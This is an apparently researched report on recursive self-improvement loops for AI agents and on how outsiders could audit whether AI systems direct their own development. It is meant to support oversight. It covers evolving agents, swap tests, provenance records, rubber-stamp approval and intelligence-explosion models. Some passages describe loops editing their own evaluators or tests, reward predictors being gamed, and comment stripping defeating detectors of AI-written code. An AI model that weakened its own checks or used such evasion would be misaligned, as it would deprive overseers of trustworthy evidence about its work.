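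*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that STOP found several search strategies in this way, including simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Simulated annealing accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck, and genetic algorithms combine parts of good solutions. Both are good methods that programmers had used for decades before STOP rediscovered them.

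A high meta-utility doesn't guarantee that an improver is good at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks used to compute the score may require different skills. For instance, an improver could become excellent at speeding up sorting routines but remain poor at revising improvers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine so that its tasks and its self-modification would draw on the same skill. Its agents solve programming problems, and improving an agent is itself a programming problem. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, its language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. Each round has five steps:

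1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Run the benchmark.** On SWE-bench, the new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200.
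5. **Keep or discard.** The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The program discards the rest.

Keeping weaker agents mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, or about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and to attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt. A human engineer might have made the same improvements.

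The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent had scored about the same on both, so the smaller set wasn't generally easier. A search that tries 80 agents on the same few tasks will probably favour some that happen to suit those tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. In the version with a frozen improver, the first agent wrote every change, even after the process had produced better coding agents.

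| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the improver frozen, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't require an agent that got better at improving agents. The remaining 11 points are evidence that self-modification helped, and the gap on Polyglot was similar. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. But removing the archive hurt performance far more than freezing the improver did, so much of the system's success came from a search procedure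 that people had designed and that the agents couldn't edit.

The gains also carried over very unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini, the first agent scored 35.6% with the same Claude model and the evolved agent scored 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result is weak evidence at best, since a gain of about one point could easily be noise.

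A benchmark score is also only a stand-in for ability, and some improvement loops have raised their scores without getting better at the task.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Programming is one of the few tasks where practice can make an agent better at editing its own code. An agent that learned to grade essays more accurately, for example, would be no better at reprogramming itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting two agents into a single editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both agents. The meta agent might add a step in which it reviews its failed edits before proposing another, and it would then use the revised procedure to make its next edit.

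This gives the system nearly as much freedom as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but without requiring a proof that each rewrite is useful. The system keeps the archive and branching search of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its agents rewrite themselves within a search that people designed.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the search by judging each agent on its descendants' performance as well as its own. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system does this because a good programmer may produce poor successors. The system's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system must estimate the measure from the descendants it has already tested.

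Another variant, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets part of the evaluation change too. It evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, and the reviewer gives an early opinion on each task. A full run of the Polyglot benchmark follows, so the loop is still evaluated on a test it didn't write.

### Loops that do less testing

Fu and colleagues report that testing takes up most of the time and money in these searches, with costs on SWE-bench reaching $22,000 or more. Their alternative, SIFT, uses a language model to judge which agents should get a full test. Each new agent first attempts four tasks, which weeds out broken code. The judge then compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents, one at a time, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.

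SIFT combines these verdicts using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far. It then chooses parents based on how the judge ranks them, how they rank on the benchmark and how often it has already used them. The search can continue from a promising agent while that agent's full test is pending.

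In 30 rounds with o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after 80 rounds. The run took less than five hours and cost $150. Three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine isn't exact, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available to write the changes and Fu and colleagues used a slightly stronger model. With another model, Qwen3-30B, SIFT scored 31.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 225. SIFT's clearest advantage there was using about a third less computing time.

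*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which Schmidhuber helped to develop. ELITE removes benchmark tests from the loop. In each generation, a language model studies the agent's code, identifies several weaknesses and writes a separate fix for each. Unchanging scripts discard any version that doesn't compile or lacks a required part. The model then reads the surviving versions, works out which fixes are compatible and combines them in one new agent. If that agent fails a stricter set of checks, the loop keeps the old one.

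On 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. These final scores differ by less than two of the 60 tasks, which is too small a gap to tell which method produces the best agent. The experiment does show that a language model can choose useful changes by reading code.

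ELITE still depends on human-written scripts, and its performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the first set of checks. Those checks establish that an agent runs, but the model itself judges which agents are better. Nothing in the loop would reveal that the agents were getting worse at real tasks. Ren and colleagues ran the benchmark separately, which is how they know the agents improved.

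Researchers can also limit what a loop can change. In Recuris, which Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, the loop can change only the agent's memory. This includes stored skills, the format for tracking progress, the rules for retrieving skills and the checks that decide whether a goal is complete. A separate agent traces each failure to one of these parts and proposes a repair. The system keeps a repair only if it fixes the original failures without lowering performance on a separate set of tasks.

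Recuris improved results in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 72.4% to 87.9% on a test of conversations that involve using tools. The loop can revise its checks on individual goals but not the final test or the agent that proposes the repairs, so it accumulates better memories without getting better at improving them.

### Loops that change the weights

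An agent that edits only its scaffold is limited by the model inside it. Multi-agent self-supervision (MASS) changes that model too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the work, judge it and suggest improvements. The model first writes a workflow that divides a research task among several copies of itself. It compares the result with the best one so far and revises the workflow. Once it has found a good workflow for each task, it runs each one several times and ranks the results. Lee and colleagues' training program then fine-tunes the model on the records of the best attempts, and the updated model takes over all three roles.

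Two cycles of this raised the model's win rate against its original version from 53.9% to 69.9% on three test tasks, as judged by a stronger outside model. The trained model also found good workflows faster, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%. This is unusually direct evidence that a loop made a model better at improving itself. Unlike the models in the Mirror Loop study, these agents could run code, so they weren't just rereading their own text.

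But two cycles don't show that the gains would continue. Lee and colleagues also report that the model's score per word fragment of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four research benchmarks. That ratio can rise because the answers get shorter, so a model that kept the same score with 20% less output would show an improvement of 1.25 times.

LM2LM trains a model to suggest better ways of training other language models. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that testing every suggestion in a typical reinforcement learning setup would take 25,600 separate training runs, or about 1,152,000 hours on a high-end chip, and cost more than $16 million. LM2LM instead uses a second language model to predict how much each suggestion would help, based on records of real experiments. The predicted gain becomes the reward for the model that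 made the suggestion.

With this method, training can favour suggestions that the predictor overrates, so that predicted gains rise while real ones don't. To correct this, LM2LM periodically carries out some of the highest-rated suggestions and gives the results to the predictor. When Lin and colleagues left out these corrections, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

The researchers tested the trained model on training setups it hadn't seen before and measured how much its suggestions reduced prediction error compared with a standard recipe. For ordinary language models, its suggestions reduced the error by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Suggestions from the model's untrained version increased the error by 7.94, while those from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol reduced it by 6.51.

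The trained model was less reliable than these averages imply. When GPT-6-sol could consult 300 experimental records, LM2LM won only 51.7% of their direct comparisons, and 39.2% of its suggestions made the target model worse, compared with 29.6% for GPT-6-sol. LM2LM did have more large successes. It also didn't redesign its own training. Lin and colleagues chose the training method, and LM2LM worked on separate models. This would become self-improvement only if someone used LM2LM's suggestions to train its successor.

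### What people keep fixed

In all these designs, people leave some parts open to change and fix others in advance.

| System | What it can change | What guides the choice of changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any of its software | Proof of higher utility | Hardware, initial axioms and initial utility function |
| STOP | The improver's code | Quality of the improver's solutions | Tasks and scoring |
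| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark scores and basic checks | Model weights, benchmark and search rules |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its editing procedure | An archive search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's | The overall structure of the search |
| SIFT | The agent's code | A model's verdicts and benchmark scores | Model weights, judge, benchmark and search rules |
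| ELITE | The agent's code | A model's reading of the code and basic checks | Model weights and checks |
| Recuris | The agent's memory | Tests on past failures and separate tasks | Model weights, tools and improvement procedure |
| MASS | Workflows and model weights | The model's own verdicts | Harness, tasks and training method |
| LM2LM | The proposing model's weights | Predicted gains, corrected by experiments | Predictor's weights, reward formula and tasks |

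The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear case of self-modification, because later agents use the changed code to write further changes. But Zhang and colleagues chose the goal and the benchmark, confined the agents to isolated environments, and limited how long each could run. AlphaEvolve also works within goals and limits set by people in a similar way, although it mostly improves programs other than itself.

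Some of these limits exist mainly because of cost. Zhang and colleagues say that their agents could in theory rewrite the scripts that train their language models, but they left this out because training is so expensive. They also suggest letting future agents change the search rules and letting the set of tasks evolve with the agents. For safety, they raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. In their experiments, each search ended after 80 rounds, a limit the researchers had set.

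## Whether an outside observer could tell the two apart

Readers can judge how far people directed the Darwin Gödel Machine because Zhang and colleagues described its benchmark, its search rules and its limits. AI companies disclose much less about how they build their models, and RAND found that they don't report on it systematically. An outside observer may have only the finished model to examine. With more access, the observer could also test the process that produced the model or read the records of that process.

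### What the finished weights can reveal

Suppose a team of engineers chooses a dataset, a network design and hyperparameters, and trains a model. At another company, an AI agent makes exactly the same choices with no human direction. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes a model's weights as the nearly deterministic result of its hyperparameters, including the random seed, and the sequence of its training data. The two runs should therefore end with the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so no test of the weights can reveal whether people or an agent directed the training.

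In practice, two developers are very unlikely to make every choice alike. If agents tended to choose differently from people, a model's weights could still be evidence of who had made the choices. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | an agent directed the work) / P(evidence | people directed the work)

If agents are three times as likely as people to produce a certain feature, finding it triples the odds that an agent was in charge. The odds don't change if both are equally likely to produce it, as when both would produce identical weights, and they barely change if the rates are similar.

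An observer can't even tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied how a company could prove that it had removed someone's data from a model. Gradient descent usually processes a small batch of examples at a time and updates each weight using the average of their slopes. Two examples with slopes of −10 and −22 average −16, and so do two with slopes of −14 and −18, so both batches change the weight by the same amount. Thudi and colleagues used this to replace examples in a training record while keeping each update the same to within a small error. They concluded that a company can't prove what data a model learned from by presenting its weights. It can only show that it followed a particular procedure, and only if someone audits that procedure.

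*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods for swapping data in this way don't match the original updates closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect them. That makes false claims about training data riskier, but it doesn't help an observer identify who chose the data, because a person and an agent can pick the same dataset without forging anything.

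### Traces of style in the code

Neither people nor agents write a model's weights directly, so the weights are unlikely to show either's style. But the training code and the scaffold are text, and researchers have built detectors for AI-written code.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested one of these on code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They made two variants of a small language model, one trained on code by people and the other on code by AI. For each token, a word or fragment of code, the detector calculates

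s = log P(token | AI-trained variant) − log P(token | human-trained variant).

A positive score means the token is more typical of AI. The detector combines these scores over a file and flags the file if any part of it seems to come from a model. It caught 48.4% of the files that AI had written or changed when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human files. Xu and colleagues consider their results an upper bound on what a detector would achieve in ordinary use.

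The detector did much worse when human code surrounded the AI's contribution. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines missed files with false alarms, it scored 90.7 on files that unfamiliar models had written from scratch, while a program that called every file human would have scored about 33. When AI had filled gaps in human files, the detector scored 50.4, compared with 39.8 for calling everything human. On a separate collection, where the typical AI passage was two lines long, it rated an AI line as more likely to be AI-written than a human line only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that completes someone's code tends to adopt that person's names and layout, which removes some of the evidence.

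The signal is also easy to weaken. Removing the comments from the code cut one version's detection rate from 47.1% to 21.4%. A detector trained on one collection of code may also not work well on another. On a collection assembled by other researchers, the best version caught 14.5% of AI-involved files at the same false-alarm rate, and 94.0% after training on examples from that collection. An observer investigating a company's private code would rarely have labelled examples from it.

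Other tests found a similar drop on unfamiliar code. In a 2026 competition on detecting AI-written code, *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reported a score of 0.993 out of 1 on validation data but 0.845 on programming languages and subjects its system hadn't seen. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reported 0.789 on unfamiliar code, compared with 0.305 for a standard baseline. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) assembled two million examples from 77 models and rated the detectors it tested "far below practical usability". Those detectors did worst on unfamiliar code, on code that people and models had written together, and on code from models trained to write like people.

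Even a perfect detector of AI-written code would not show whether a person or an agent is directing a project. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code in both cases, so finding AI-written code barely changes the odds that an agent is directing the work.

Unusual designs might be better evidence than style. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. One accepted version included a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but the rule's penalty left the ranking of solutions unchanged, so it never affected which one the agent picked. The researchers couldn't tell which parts of the final agent improved its performance and which were leftovers from earlier rewrites.

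Useless code of this kind is weak evidence that an automated search produced the program, because engineers leave useless code behind too. The same agent's method for dividing its effort between new and old ideas came from a well-known 2002 algorithm. A system that learned to program from people's code will often choose the designs that people would.

### Why a better product doesn't prove a better improver

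If an observer can't tell from the finished product, they could study the process that made it. Published research gives some idea of how often anyone tests such a process properly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for work on recursive self-improvement (RSI) up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 studies that had run an improvement loop and reported the results. Of these, 90 described their own systems as RSI. The census separates five claims, because evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

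| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs | RSI studies reporting the closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes, with an independent grader | 54 of 90 (60%) used such tasks |
| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | The same independent test after successive rounds | 27 of the 45 making the claim |
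| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when someone runs it again | Two or more complete runs, each tested independently | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | 4 of the 26 making the claim |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost | No count |

These figures probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant did much of the coding, and an independent person then coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled 177 disagreements between the two and sided with the person in 174. Among the RSI studies in that sample, 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. The census also covers only papers that use the phrase, so it omits similar work under other names and work that companies keep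 private.

Tests on unused tasks matter because a loop can appear to improve without getting better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens when a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and each score includes some random error. The loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. On average, it accepts about four changes, and its best score ends about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the apparent gain is about 5 points.

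That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but it is a useful comparison for AIDE², which proposed 99 rewrites in its main run and accepted seven. Two further runs accepted two and four. These counts alone would be weak evidence of progress. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in selecting the rewrites, on which the final agent matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

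Even a real gain in the product doesn't show that the improver has got better. In the main AIDE² run, the engineers' agent wrote all 99 rewrites and never changed. The loop produced a better research agent but did not use that agent to make further improvements, which a reader could easily miss in a paper with "self-improvement" in its title.

When a loop does change its improver, the system the improver works on changes too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting systems, A and B, that have the same score. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems far better, although the two are equally good. A later improver can also seem worse than it is when the system nears the top of its benchmark, because even an excellent improver has little left to gain.

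A record of such a loop shows only the pairings of system state and improver that occurred. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, no number of ordinary runs can reveal what another improver would have achieved from the same state. To find out, someone has to arrange a pairing that the loop would not have produced.

### A swap test

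A swap test creates that pairing by giving an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a starting system and the same budget. In an invented example, a coding agent solves 40 of 100 test problems, and its improver raises the score to 50 in the first round. The loop then revises the improver, and the revised version raises the score to 56 in the second round. The gain has fallen from 10 points to 6, so the improver seems to have got worse.

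To check, an auditor restores the original agent, which solved 40 problems. The auditor gives each improver a fresh copy and the same amount of computing, and repeats this three times. The improvers choose their changes without using any of the 100 problems.

| Improver (invented results) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Gain over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 10 |
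| Revised | 54 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 17 |

The revised improver scores 7 points better from this starting point. Its gain was smaller in the second round because the agent was already stronger and the remaining problems were harder. The standard deviation within each group is 3, so the standard error of the difference is √(3²/3 + 3²/3), or about 2.4 points. The 7-point advantage is nearly three times that. If the standard deviation had been four times as large, the standard error would be nearly 10 points, and the same advantage could easily be chance.

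Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison. Seven compared a loop that could revise its improver with one that couldn't, as the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did. That comparison shows whether allowing revisions helps over a whole run, but not whether a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point, because the two loops soon work on different agents.

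*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) is one of the four studies with a full swap test. It made two copies of a system that had already been improved once. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the revised improver added 7.2 to the other. Over five rounds, the version that kept revising its improver gained about 50% more per round than the version that didn't. Its progress eventually flattened, but at a higher level.

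The results of the other swap tests depended on the conditions. STOP's revised improver beat its original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral models. MASS also passed its swap test, but one of the two outside judges was a model that had generated its practice tasks. MASS showed no gain on two benchmarks that scored answers by running code.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test that they call an ignition test. They used an agent that AIDE² had discovered midway through its main run as the improver and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role, from the same start. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. They considered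 a firm answer too expensive, since it would need more runs and a full set of outside benchmarks for each.

An outside auditor would face the same costs and would also need working copies of both improvers. Even then, a swap test can't show who revised the improver. In the invented example, the results would be the same if an engineer had rewritten it between rounds. The test can show that an improver has become better, which is necessary for recursive self-improvement, but the auditor would need to know the system's history to tell whether the system made the change itself.

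### Records of who made each change

A company's provenance record can contain that history. Version-control software stores each set of code changes, called a commit, with its time and author, and review systems store approvals. Experiment logs list what ran, the settings used, and the results. Scheduling systems record which account requested computing power and how much it received.

Each of these records provides only partial evidence. A commit shows which account saved the code, but an agent may have been using an engineer's account. An experiment log can show that a test ran without showing who thought of it. Compute records show which ideas received resources, but the person who requested the chips may have been following an agent's recommendation.

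The records are more informative when read together. Suppose one experiment ends at 3:00 a.m., an agent's account starts a different one four minutes later, and no person sends the agent a message in between. The agent almost certainly chose the second experiment. But if the log also contains a plan an engineer wrote the previous afternoon, listing both experiments and the conditions for running the second, the engineer chose it. An investigator with only the commits could not tell these cases apart.

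Records can also reveal human work in a process that looks automatic. In a robotics project that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, an agent proposed new skills over 123 rounds, and people made about two repairs to its harness for every skill change the system accepted. Without a record of those repairs, an observer would overestimate how much the agent had done alone.

Changes to the evaluator need the most careful records because they change what counts as an improvement. In 14 of the 90 RSI studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard to check the changes against. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend recording what changed, why, who authorised it, and how the system scored on a fixed test before and after.

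Outsiders can read such records only if a company opens them or a law requires it to. The research organisation METR has inspected Anthropic, for instance, but the findings METR published contain redactions.

### What proof of training can show

An outsider who does receive records has to know whether they are genuine. One safeguard is to hash each file, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which a developer hashes the initial weights, the training data and the order in which training used the data, then combines the hashes into a single fingerprint and signs it. A verifier can later ask for the files, check them against the signed fingerprint and repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model.

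Repeating a whole training run would be very expensive for a large model, so other schemes check parts of it. In proof of learning, which Thudi and colleagues describe, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals. A verifier starts from one copy, repeats the recorded steps and checks that the result is close to the next copy. The check has to allow small differences because chips vary in how they round numbers.

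*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. The developer commits to a random seed that the verifier can confirm, which limits later attempts to invent a false training history. The verifier also tests saved copies of the model on particular examples. Models temporarily do better on data they have just seen, so an unusually good result suggests that an example was in the recent training data. In the paper's experiments, the checks caught every known attack on proof of learning.

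These methods usually require the verifier to see some of the data or weights, which companies treat as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting a developer prove a statement about private files without revealing the files. For example, a developer could commit to a dataset and a set of weights, then prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, researchers are only beginning to formalise such proofs of training and build prototypes.

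These methods can show, at best, that a stated procedure produced certain weights, but not who chose the procedure. A verifier checks a record of hyperparameters, training data and copies of the weights, and that record could be identical whether an engineer or an agent directed the work.

A company could require a person to sign each training plan before the run starts. The signature would show that someone with that person's key signed the plan by a certain time. It would be useful evidence against a company that tried to invent human approval afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the person understood the plan or would have refused a bad one.

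### Approval that exists only on paper

An approval record doesn't establish whether a person directed the changes. An engineer who approves 2,000 lines of an agent's changes after 40 seconds can't have read them, but may still have directed the work. An auditor would have to check whether the engineer had discussed the design with the agent beforehand or relied on a test that would catch a serious mistake.

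A longer review doesn't prove understanding either. Srikanth and colleagues had every rewrite that AIDE² accepted and plenty of time to study them, but still found the final agent difficult to interpret. A company reviewer could spend an hour on similar code and approve it without knowing why it worked.

One of those rewrites shows what an approver might miss. The program that scored one of the tasks had a fault: if a solution failed one test case, the scoring crashed for all of them. The agent's new code included a patch for this, which it described in a note as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". The note was accurate, and the patch repaired the test instead of exploiting it. But an agent weakening the test could have attached the same note, and a record containing only that note and a person's approval would look the same in both cases.

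An auditor could learn more from how reviewers behave over time. If they have approved 5,000 changes in a row without a rejection or a question, they may be approving automatically, or the changes may all have been good. The auditor could ask reviewers to explain a sample of the changes they approved, or to predict what would happen if the company removed one of those changes. More directly, the auditor could submit changes with known faults and count how many the reviewers reject. This tests whether a person could and would have stopped a bad change, which the approval log alone can't establish.

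### Signals visible from outside a company

Without a company's cooperation, an observer can watch how often it releases models, how much those models improve and how many chips it uses. Releases might come faster if AI systems were directing their own development, but also if the company had hired more people, bought more chips, decided to release smaller upgrades or responded to a competitor. The interval between releases depends on business decisions and safety testing as well as research. A company whose research had sped up greatly could release less often if it kept its best models for internal use.

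Some invented numbers show how little such a signal might shift an observer's estimate. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents are directing a company's research, so the odds are 1 to 9. Releases then speed up, which the observer considers 60% likely if agents are in charge and 40% likely if people are. Dividing 60% by 40% gives 1.5, so by Bayes' rule the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. Several weak signals could add up to a strong one, but only if they are reasonably independent. Faster releases, larger model improvements and rising compute use can all result from the same new data centre.

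Compute use is harder to disguise than the reasons for a release date, at least for large training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a monitoring scheme in which a data centre logs snapshots of the weights during training. A verifier would then ask the developer for a training record that reproduces each snapshot. If the verifier could reliably recognise fake records, this could reveal the hyperparameters and data behind every large run. Developers would probably refuse to reveal this information, according to the paper. Even if they agreed, the verifier would learn what the company had trained but not who had directed the training.

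Monitoring on this scale would also miss much of the self-modification that researchers have already demonstrated. An agent can edit its own scaffold without a training run. On a company's electricity or cloud bill, a search as cheap as SIFT's would look like a few programmers using a coding assistant.

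## The argument that self-improvement would accelerate

Some published improvement loops slowed down, as MetaRSI's did. Others, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, ended at a limit people had set. But an older argument predicts that if a loop covered all of AI research, each generation of AI would build the next one faster, and progress would speed up without more people or chips.

### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

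The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machine self-improvement would accelerate. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this depends on repetition, with each machine designing a successor that is better at design than itself.

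Good's machine starts out better than everyone at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky lowered that requirement in the early 2000s with his idea of a seed AI, a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. A seed AI could start well below human ability at most things if it programmed well enough that each rewrite made the next one easier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps coining it.

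The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into explicit premises in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. He argued that if people reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, the same method will produce AI above the human level, and that AI will be better at extending the method. His argument relies on a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, which could keep a system from using its abilities.

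For present-day AI research, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI research.
2. That work produces systems that are better at AI research.
3. Further improvements don't become too much harder to find.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, data or time, holds the loop back.

Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but he did not address harder problems or bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues argue that either could cancel the gains, so they reject the common assumption that fully automating AI research would be enough for acceleration.

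### More researchers and better ones

One objection to the first premise is that research takes judgement as well as labour, and AI may lack the "taste" to choose good problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reply that AI research may be easier to automate than most jobs because it happens on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. The paper's twenty or so co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

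Even if AI researchers were only as good as people, there could be far more of them than the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

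This estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use all those chips for research instead of serving customers. It also counts an eight-hour run as a full day of expert work, whatever the run achieved.

One objection to the second premise is that a better AI product isn't necessarily better at improving AI, and few studies have run a swap test to find out. But AI research can increase the number of AI workers without making any model smarter. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

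However, running more copies of an AI may not make up for a lack of ability. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would be more valuable than gains in efficiency, but nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

### A simple growth model

The third premise is easiest to examine with a formula. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much research a fixed set of chips can do. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Then suppose that

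A = E^r

The exponent r is the return to research. Doubling the quality A requires multiplying the total effort E by 2^(1/r), which means twice the effort if r is 1 and four times the effort if r is 0.5.

With a fixed human workforce, E grows by the same amount every month, so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. Even at r = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as long, so progress slows and there is no runaway.

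Now suppose AI does all the research, and the effort made each month grows in proportion to A. The next doubling still needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the workforce now gets through twice as much each month. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The results depend heavily on r:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
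| First doubling (assumed) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 39 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |

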